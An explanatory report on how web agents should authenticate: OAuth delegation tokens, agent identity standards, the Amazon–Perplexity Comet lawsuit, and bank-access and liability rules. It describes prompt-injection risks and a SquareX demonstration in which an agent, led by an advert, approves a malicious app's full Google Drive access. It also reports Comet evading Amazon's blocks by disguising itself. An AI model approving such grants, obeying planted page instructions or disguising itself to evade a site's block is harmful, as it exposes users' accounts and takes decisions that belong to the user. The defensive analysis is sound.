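An agent that signs in with the user's password, or works in a browser where the user is already signed in, impersonates the user. If it cancels an order, the shop's records show only that the user cancelled it. With delegation, the service can identify both the user and the agent acting for them.

The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. A paper written for it, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, in which the agent acts for the user under its own identity. A shop that can identify the agent could then accept a payment from the user but refuse the same payment from the agent. The user could also cut off the agent without changing the password. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that giving agents passwords has quickly become common, and calls credential sharing "a bad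 idea in all contexts" because it hides who did what.

An agent with its own name is easier to trace than one that impersonates the user, but if it has full access to the account, it can do just as much damage.

### From shared passwords to OAuth

Other software had the same problem long before web agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. The crude solution is to give the calendar company the airline password. The company then has to store it, and can cancel flights as well as read about them. To end that access, the user has to change the password, which also cuts off any other service that uses it.

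OAuth solves this by having the airline issue a token to the calendar. The current version, OAuth 2.0, also lets access continue while the user is offline, so the calendar can retrieve flight changes overnight.

Suppose the shoe shop supports OAuth and has an application programming interface (API), which lets software request data without using the shop's web pages, and that the agent's developer has registered its software with the shop. A typical grant of access by a user called Sam then has six steps.

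1. The software opens the shop's authorisation page in the browser. The request includes the software's registered identifier, the permission it wants, a return address, and a hash (a scrambled copy) of a random secret that it has just generated.
2. Sam signs in to the shop, which displays the software's name and the permission it wants.
3. If Sam approves, the shop sends the browser to the return address with a one-time code.
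4. The software sends the shop the code and the original secret. The shop hashes the secret and compares it with the copy from the first step, so a thief who intercepted only the code can't use it.
5. The shop issues an access token that expires after, say, ten minutes. It may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens while Sam is away.
6. The software attaches the access token to a request for Sam's orders. The shop checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then returns the shipping date.

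The password goes only to the shop. Sam still has to type it on the genuine page, though.

The model doesn't need to see the token either, because the harness can hold it and attach it to requests. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) says that a language model must not have access to credentials, since a planted instruction could make it disclose them.

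### A token that names the user and the agent

An ordinary OAuth token may identify the user and the registered software without identifying the agent that acted. An on-behalf-of token names the user and the agent in separate fields. For the shoe order, it might contain the following:

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | sam-4821 | The user who delegated the task |
| act | order-agent-17 | The agent acting for the user |
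| aud | api.northgate-shoes.example | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | orders:read | The permitted actions |
| exp | 14:10 today | The time when the token expires |

The shop signs the token, so the agent can't change "orders:read" to something broader without invalidating the signature.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed a way to issue tokens that name the user, the software and the agent. According to WorkOS, a company that sells identity software, the proposal adds two parameters to the usual OAuth grant. The consent page names the agent, and the agent proves its own identity when it collects the token. No working group had adopted the proposal when it expired in February 2026.

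### What a thief gets

Let *U* be the set of things Sam may do at the shop and *S* the set of actions that the token's scope covers. The agent may do only what is in both sets:

*E* = *U* ∩ *S*

Sam is allowed to read orders, change the delivery address and pay with a saved card. The scope covers only reading orders, so *E* contains only that permission. If a planted review leads the agent to try to redirect the parcel, the harness can send the request, but the shop will refuse it whether or not the model detects anything wrong.

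A thief who steals the token faces the same limits.

| What the thief could do | With the token | With the password |
|---|---|---|
| Read past orders and the addresses on them | Yes, until the token expires | Yes |
| Change the delivery address | No | Yes |
| Pay with the saved card | No | Yes, unless the shop or bank requires another check |
| Lock Sam out by changing the password | No | Usually |
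| Get into Sam's other accounts | No | Yes, wherever Sam reused the password |

The order history still shows where Sam lives and what Sam buys, which would help someone write a convincing delivery scam. A stolen refresh token could also extend the thief's access well beyond ten minutes.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends binding a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. But key binding doesn't help if a page misleads the agent, because the harness has the key and will sign the agent's requests. A misled agent that can read orders and send messages could still leak the order history.

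The token also has to be the agent's only way into the account. If the browser is already signed in to the shop, the agent can open the address page and change the address even if the token doesn't permit it.

### Authenticated delegation

South and colleagues' proposal, from January 2025, would let a service verify who delegated a task to an agent, which agent it was and what the agent may do. The user signs in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other services, and registers the agent there. The agent then carries information in three tokens:

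- **User ID token:** the provider's existing token, which identifies the user.
- **Agent ID token:** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **Delegation token:** contains references to both ID tokens, the agent's permissions and an expiry time or a way to revoke it. The user signs it.

The description of an agent's limitations could prevent some mistakes that don't involve attackers. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that uses a doctor's login on a medical portal. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment that it can't process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. If the portal had a description showing that the agent couldn't process video, it could send that part to a person for review.

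South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as "read this folder". They would enforce the resource limits, because conventional software can check them reliably. A language model could translate the user's plain-language request into a list of permitted resources for the user to correct. Once the user approves the list, a deceptive page can't extend it.

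But the translation could be wrong, and the user could miss the error. The paper leaves tests of the translation's reliability to future work. According to the paper, users may also have to sign in separately for each service, and the OpenID provider could track what an agent does across all of them.

The OpenID Foundation paper, published nine months later, has the same lead author, so it isn't an independent endorsement. According to the paper, existing OAuth systems work well when the user is present and the agent stays within one organisation's systems, or connects a consumer to their own services. They may be inadequate when an agent works unattended or across organisations.

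### Published standards and drafts

OAuth 2.0 is a published standard that services have used for years, but most of the agent-specific work is much less settled. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the main standards and proposals in *AI Identity* and found that none covers an agent's identity from creation to accountability. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta have developed their own identity products for agents, but South notes that these work together only to a limited extent. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 21.9% of organisations gave agents independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are fixed secrets that don't show which agent is using them.

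The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, updated their draft in July 2026. It combines existing standards, requires each agent to have its own identifier and recommends short-lived credentials. It doesn't cover how to work out which permissions a task needs, so a system that followed it would still need something like the necessity test.

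Two more individual drafts build on OAuth. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines extensions that record the user's consent and pass permissions through several agents. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes tokens that work only for a particular resource and sender.

OAuth 2.1, an update with stricter security requirements, was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* list, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way to connect language models to outside tools, already requires it.

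**NIST.** In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a possible NIST project on applying existing standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of them, but the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on the project's scope and feasibility. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence" and replaces "AI" on the page.)

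In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced a working group on agent authentication. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it. The group wants to let users authorise an agent's actions without exposing their credentials, and to let services verify that authorisation.

A separate FIDO group is working on payments, starting from designs by Google and Mastercard. In Google's design, the user signs an instruction, such as what to buy and on what conditions, then signs the actual basket before the agent pays. The agent can sign the basket instead if the user authorised that in advance and the purchase meets the conditions exactly. The alliance has not announced a finished specification from either group, and NIST describes FIDO's work on credentials for agents as "still in early phases".

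### Absent users and chains of agents

Critics say that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that only one piece of software then uses the permission. Suppose Sam asks an agent to pursue a refund over a week, and the agent has a second agent deal with the courier. The first agent needs permission to open a complaint while Sam is asleep. The second agent needs a token too. If the first agent shares its own, the second gets all the same permissions, and the shop's records name the wrong agent.

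Ibrahim and Li (*Overlaying Governance*, 2026) add that an OAuth token's contents are fixed once a service issues it, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no way to manage a chain of agents.

A user who is away can receive a consent request on their phone, and the agent can continue with other work until they answer. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't answer at the speed agents work. South gives the example of an advertising agent that makes hundreds of changes within seconds of one instruction. The user could instead approve a policy in advance, such as a spending limit, and receive requests only for unusual actions. But South acknowledges that permissions broad enough for whatever might come up are hard to reconcile with least privilege.

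For chains of agents, the usual proposal is that each delegation may keep or reduce the permissions but never add to them:

*Sₙ₊₁* ⊆ *Sₙ*

where *Sₙ* is the set of permissions held by the *n*th agent. The first agent could exchange its token at the shop's authorisation server for one that covers only the delivery status. This adds a delay but lets the server keep track of the tokens. With other formats, such as macaroons, an agent can create a narrower token without contacting the server. The difficulty is that if Sam then withdraws permission, nothing automatically cancels the tokens that agents have already passed on. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, so that a late cancellation does less harm.

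Ibrahim and Li propose checking the whole chain of delegation at each request, and also checking conditions such as whether the permission has expired or the agent is running on secure hardware. They measured the method's running time on large synthetic permission systems, so their results don't show how it would work across websites with different owners.

In their survey, Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that limits each approval to one specific operation. A separate custodian holds the credential and carries out that operation only if it matches what the user approved. This could suit payments, where the user cares about the exact amount and recipient.

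These criticisms matter less for checking an order, because Sam is usually there to approve the request and one agent can do the whole job. The more immediate problem is that the shop may not offer tokens.

### Sites without an API and scopes that are too broad

If a small shop has a login form but no API for outside software, an agent can reach Sam's order history only through the web pages, using Sam's session. South points out that agents operating a browser bypass the permission controls built into APIs, so even a shop whose API enforces narrow scopes could let the same agent do everything Sam can on its website.

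Registration is another obstacle, because an agent may visit thousands of sites that its developer has never dealt with. Some systems let software register automatically. South warns that this can leave a service with many clients that it can't link to an accountable developer.

Even where OAuth is available, the service decides which scopes to offer. A shop might have a single "orders" scope that covers reading, changing and cancelling orders. The agent's developer can't request less than the smallest scope, and Sam can only accept or refuse it. NIST mentions a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more specific permissions. A shop could use it to issue a token for reading one order, but the shop would have to build support for the extension first.

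Pasting a password into a chat is currently easier than using the secure option, and NIST concludes that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also the easy one.

### When an agent approves a malicious grant

OAuth also creates a new way to deceive an agent. An attacker can register an app and lead the agent to the real service's consent page, where the agent gives the app access to the user's account. *Browser AI Agents*, a Security Boulevard post by the browser-security company SquareX, describes a 2025 demonstration of this attack with Browser Use.

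A user asked the agent to research Silicon Valley startups and send a summary to a colleague through a file-sharing site. The agent searched for one and opened the top result, an advertisement for SquareX's fake malicious app. It chose to sign up with Google and, on Google's real consent page, approved the app's request to see, edit, create and delete all of the user's Google Drive files. The agent then sent the summary as asked, so the user had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

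The attack didn't need the user's password. A destination check would have passed, because the consent page really was Google's. A password vault or passkey wouldn't have helped either, because the mistake came after the login.

SquareX sells software that blocks risky grants of this kind. It demonstrated the attack on an older system, and it doesn't say in the post which model it used or how often the attack failed. SquareX also claims that a person might have noticed the unfamiliar app and excessive permissions, but it didn't test people on the same task. Hossen's later experiment is better evidence that the weakness persists, because its agents also approved access their users hadn't requested.

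An agent should treat approving another app's access as a separate decision from signing in, even on a page where the user is already signed in. Software can recognise the consent pages of major providers and pause there until the user has seen the app's name and the permissions it wants. If the task is to send a summary to one colleague and the app asks for permission to delete every file in the user's Drive, the agent should refuse. If the agent has already approved the app, the user should remove it in the account's settings, because changing the password may not cancel the app's token.

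## Whether the website must also permit the agent

A website may object to an agent logging in even when the user has approved the login, the task requires it, and the page is genuine. Suppose Sam wants an agent to check a shoe order, but the shop's terms ban automated tools. Sam is allowed to log in to the account, but it is less clear that Sam can give the agent's developer access after the shop has refused it.

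In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and allows some victims to sue. Contract law separately covers what Sam agreed to when opening the account. A shop can lose a CFAA claim and still have a good contract claim.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's contacts from several social networks. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. In 2008 Power Ventures promised $100 to the first hundred people who recruited a hundred friends, and when a user agreed to participate, its software sent invitations to that user's friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling Power Ventures to stop, then blocked its IP address. Power Ventures switched to other addresses and continued.

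The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided the case in 2016. It accepted that Power Ventures could reasonably have thought the users' consent was enough until the letter arrived. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when the platform's users have consented.

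The judges compared the situation to borrowing from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend can lend someone the key, but the bank can still turn that person away for arriving with a shotgun, so the borrower needs permission from both. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. Power Ventures lost because it kept accessing the site after Facebook had specifically told it to stop.

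The user's permission wasn't enough on these facts. But Power Ventures connected to Facebook from its own computers, and that detail was decisive in a case about a web agent ten years later.

### Amazon's case against Comet

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. The law firm Ropes & Gray writes in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), its analysis of the case, that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon blocked Comet anyway by recognising its technical fingerprint, and Perplexity then released an update that evaded the block.

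Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents. Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and a similar California law. Its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), called the conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

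Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's rights. It said Comet visits a site with the user's credentials and permissions, so a site that admits the user has no grounds to exclude the user's assistant. In its appeal, it said the agent acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

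Amazon replied that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving itself, even when it works through the user's computer (summarised in MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI*, 2025). If Amazon is right, Comet is in much the same position as Power Ventures.

In March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Courthouse News reported that Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes the ruling as the first to extend *Power Ventures* to AI agents.

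The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Why the appeals court disagreed

At the hearing in June, the judges were unsure who was doing what. Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung's suggestion that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. That description is close to the bank vault comparison and would have favoured Amazon. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which the statute requires.

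On 4 August 2026 the court vacated the injunction. Its reasoning, as Ropes & Gray set it out, went roughly as follows.

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
2. That leaves the user and Perplexity. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon.
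3. The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, and Perplexity doesn't.
4. Courts should read an unclear criminal statute narrowly. Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for browsing with an assistant.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* on the second step. The earlier judges had concentrated on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures was accessing Facebook. The California claim failed for the same reason, even though the state law is broader than the federal one, as McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

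The court held that Perplexity probably wasn't the party that needed permission. It didn't hold that a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. It wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the court declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site.

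An agent's legal position may therefore depend on where its browser runs. An extension on the user's laptop resembles Comet. A remote browser on the developer's computers contacts the website directly, which is more like Power Ventures, and Ropes & Gray warn that this design might get a different result. The remote browser is safer for the user, because a misled agent can reach less of their life, but it may expose the developer to a stronger lawsuit.

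### The case since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence about Perplexity's own servers. The court had relied on an early record of how Comet works, so new evidence about the servers could matter a great deal.

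*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. That claim would avoid the problem that a tool can't "access" anything, because it concerns what people did themselves.

The latest ruling removed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that the claims are legally plausible if Amazon's allegations are true. The August decision still stands, and neither side has won the case yet.

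### What the terms of service can still do

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Those terms are a contract with Sam, and breaking a contract is different from hacking.

The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone exceeds authorised access under the CFAA by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted information for a bad purpose. The IAPP article argues that Amazon's dispute was contractual from the start and that neither of its CFAA claims seems to survive *Van Buren*.

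A contract claim can still be expensive. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm also lists interference with property and unfair competition as possible claims against developers.

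Two kinds of term matter most for a login by an agent:

- **Bans on agents.** When Meta's assistant Muse began shopping on Amazon in September 2026, Amazon blocked it and showed users a notice. It said that continued access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions to which customers had agreed.
- **Password clauses.** Amazon's conditions make customers responsible for keeping their password confidential and for what happens under their account. Many other services have similar clauses. Pasting a password into a chat probably breaks such a clause. A vault fill is harder to classify.

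These terms mostly put the user at risk. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity isn't responsible, and whether Amazon could sue them. A shop is much more likely to close an account than to sue a customer over a delivery date. But losing an account can also be serious if it holds years of purchases or a gift-card balance.

If an agent knows that a website bans agents, it could reduce this risk by telling the user before it signs in. The user may then decide to check the order themselves, which takes a minute. An agent that disguises itself to get past the ban has made a decision that belongs to the user, who is bound by the contract.

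### User choice and the site's control

The Ninth Circuit thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Perplexity claims that Amazon has a commercial motive. It said in a statement reported in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements, and it told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools.

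Others worry about tools unrelated to shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which joined the American Civil Liberties Union in supporting Perplexity, argued that journalists and researchers study platforms with software that relies on access volunteered by users. If platforms could turn such access into computer misuse by objecting to it, much of that work could end. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, goes further and argues that the law should presume that an agent acting for a user is authorised.

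Amazon's security argument also has substance. Its complaint cited research by Brave Software and LayerX on flaws in Comet. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* says these flaws let attackers steal credentials through indirect prompt injection. Later demonstrations against Comet and its competitors had similar results. A shop has to deal with the fraudulent orders and angry customers when an agent goes wrong, and it can't watch for misled agents if they look exactly like people.

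Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison combines two demands. A shop has a good reason to know that an agent is placing an order, since it could then ask for extra confirmation before changing an address. Its reason for refusing every agent is weaker when the customer could do the same thing by hand, and weaker still if the shop offers its own agent. Perplexity's objection to identifying itself has some merit, because a shop that can recognise a competitor's agent can also block it.

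A rule could both require agents to identify themselves and limit the reasons a site may refuse them. The European Union adopted such a rule for banks.

### How banks handled shared passwords

Budgeting and payment companies used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, log in as them and copy what they needed from the pages. Banks objected for many of the reasons Amazon now gives.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, gave customers the right to use such companies without the bank's agreement. A bank can't require the company to sign a contract with it first. The company must be authorised or registered with a regulator, get the customer's explicit consent, and identify itself to the bank each time it connects. A company that reads account information may look only at the accounts the customer chose. The bank can refuse access for justified and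 documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access.

Under detailed technical rules that took effect in September 2019, a bank can provide a separate interface for these companies or let them use the customer's own login pages, as long as they can identify themselves there. The rules therefore ended anonymous logins but still allow some logins that use the customer's credentials.

A general web agent can't rely on these rights if its developer has no licence. It is less clear whether an agent that occasionally reads out a bank balance is providing a regulated service, and PSD2 wasn't written with web agents in mind.

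The European Commission proposed a revision in June 2023, and EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The proposal makes dedicated interfaces the normal route and requires banks to give customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw permissions. An agent's access would then resemble the scoped tokens described earlier, and banks would have to offer it.

The United States has no equally settled rule. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finished an open-banking rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule would have required banks to share a customer's data with authorised companies through an interface that doesn't accept the customer's own password. Banks sued, and in 2025 the bureau decided to reconsider the rule. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished its reconsideration.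 After the order, access still depended largely on agreements between banks and data companies, and on older methods such as shared passwords.

### Who pays when the agent is deceived

Suppose Sam gives an agent a bank password, and the agent types it into a fake page. A thief then transfers $2,000 out of the account.

In the US, Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, generally limits Sam's loss to $50 if Sam tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. After that the limit is usually $500, but there is no limit on later transfers that Sam could have prevented by reporting the theft within 60 days of a bank statement. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. The official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access from the customer by fraud. The text wasn't written for cases where software enters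 the password into the fake page, but it would be odd if the rule protected Sam only when Sam typed it.

Sam's position is worse if the agent sends the $2,000 to a fraudulent seller. Under Regulation E, a transfer isn't unauthorised if it was made by a person to whom the customer gave the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that the permission had ended. A bank could argue that the agent, or its developer, is such a person. Sam could reply, using the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, that the agent is only a tool, but then Sam arguably made the transfer and so authorised it. Either argument could leave Sam with the loss, although the August ruling interpreted a different statute and isn't binding on this point.

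Under PSD2, a customer normally bears at most €50 of an unauthorised payment, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. When a licensed payment company was involved, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from that company if it was at fault. No such arrangement covers an unlicensed agent. A bank might argue that giving the agent a password was gross negligence, and whether that argument succeeds could depend on the national court and on how the agent handled the password.

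Payment law doesn't cover most other harms. If a misled agent exposes Sam's order history or cancels a booking, Sam would have to rely on the service's goodwill or bring a claim against the developer. In response, the service can cite the clause that makes Sam responsible for activity in the account, and the developer its own terms, which typically limit what it owes. The Ninth Circuit expressly left tort claims open, so a court could still find a developer negligent for something like letting its agent type passwords without checking the site's address.

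Sam would also need to prove what happened. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction, AI Agent Logs Emerge as eDiscovery Issue* points out that records of an agent's actions can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the developer's systems. A saved copy of the approval request would help show whether Sam agreed to this login or the agent was following instructions on a web page.
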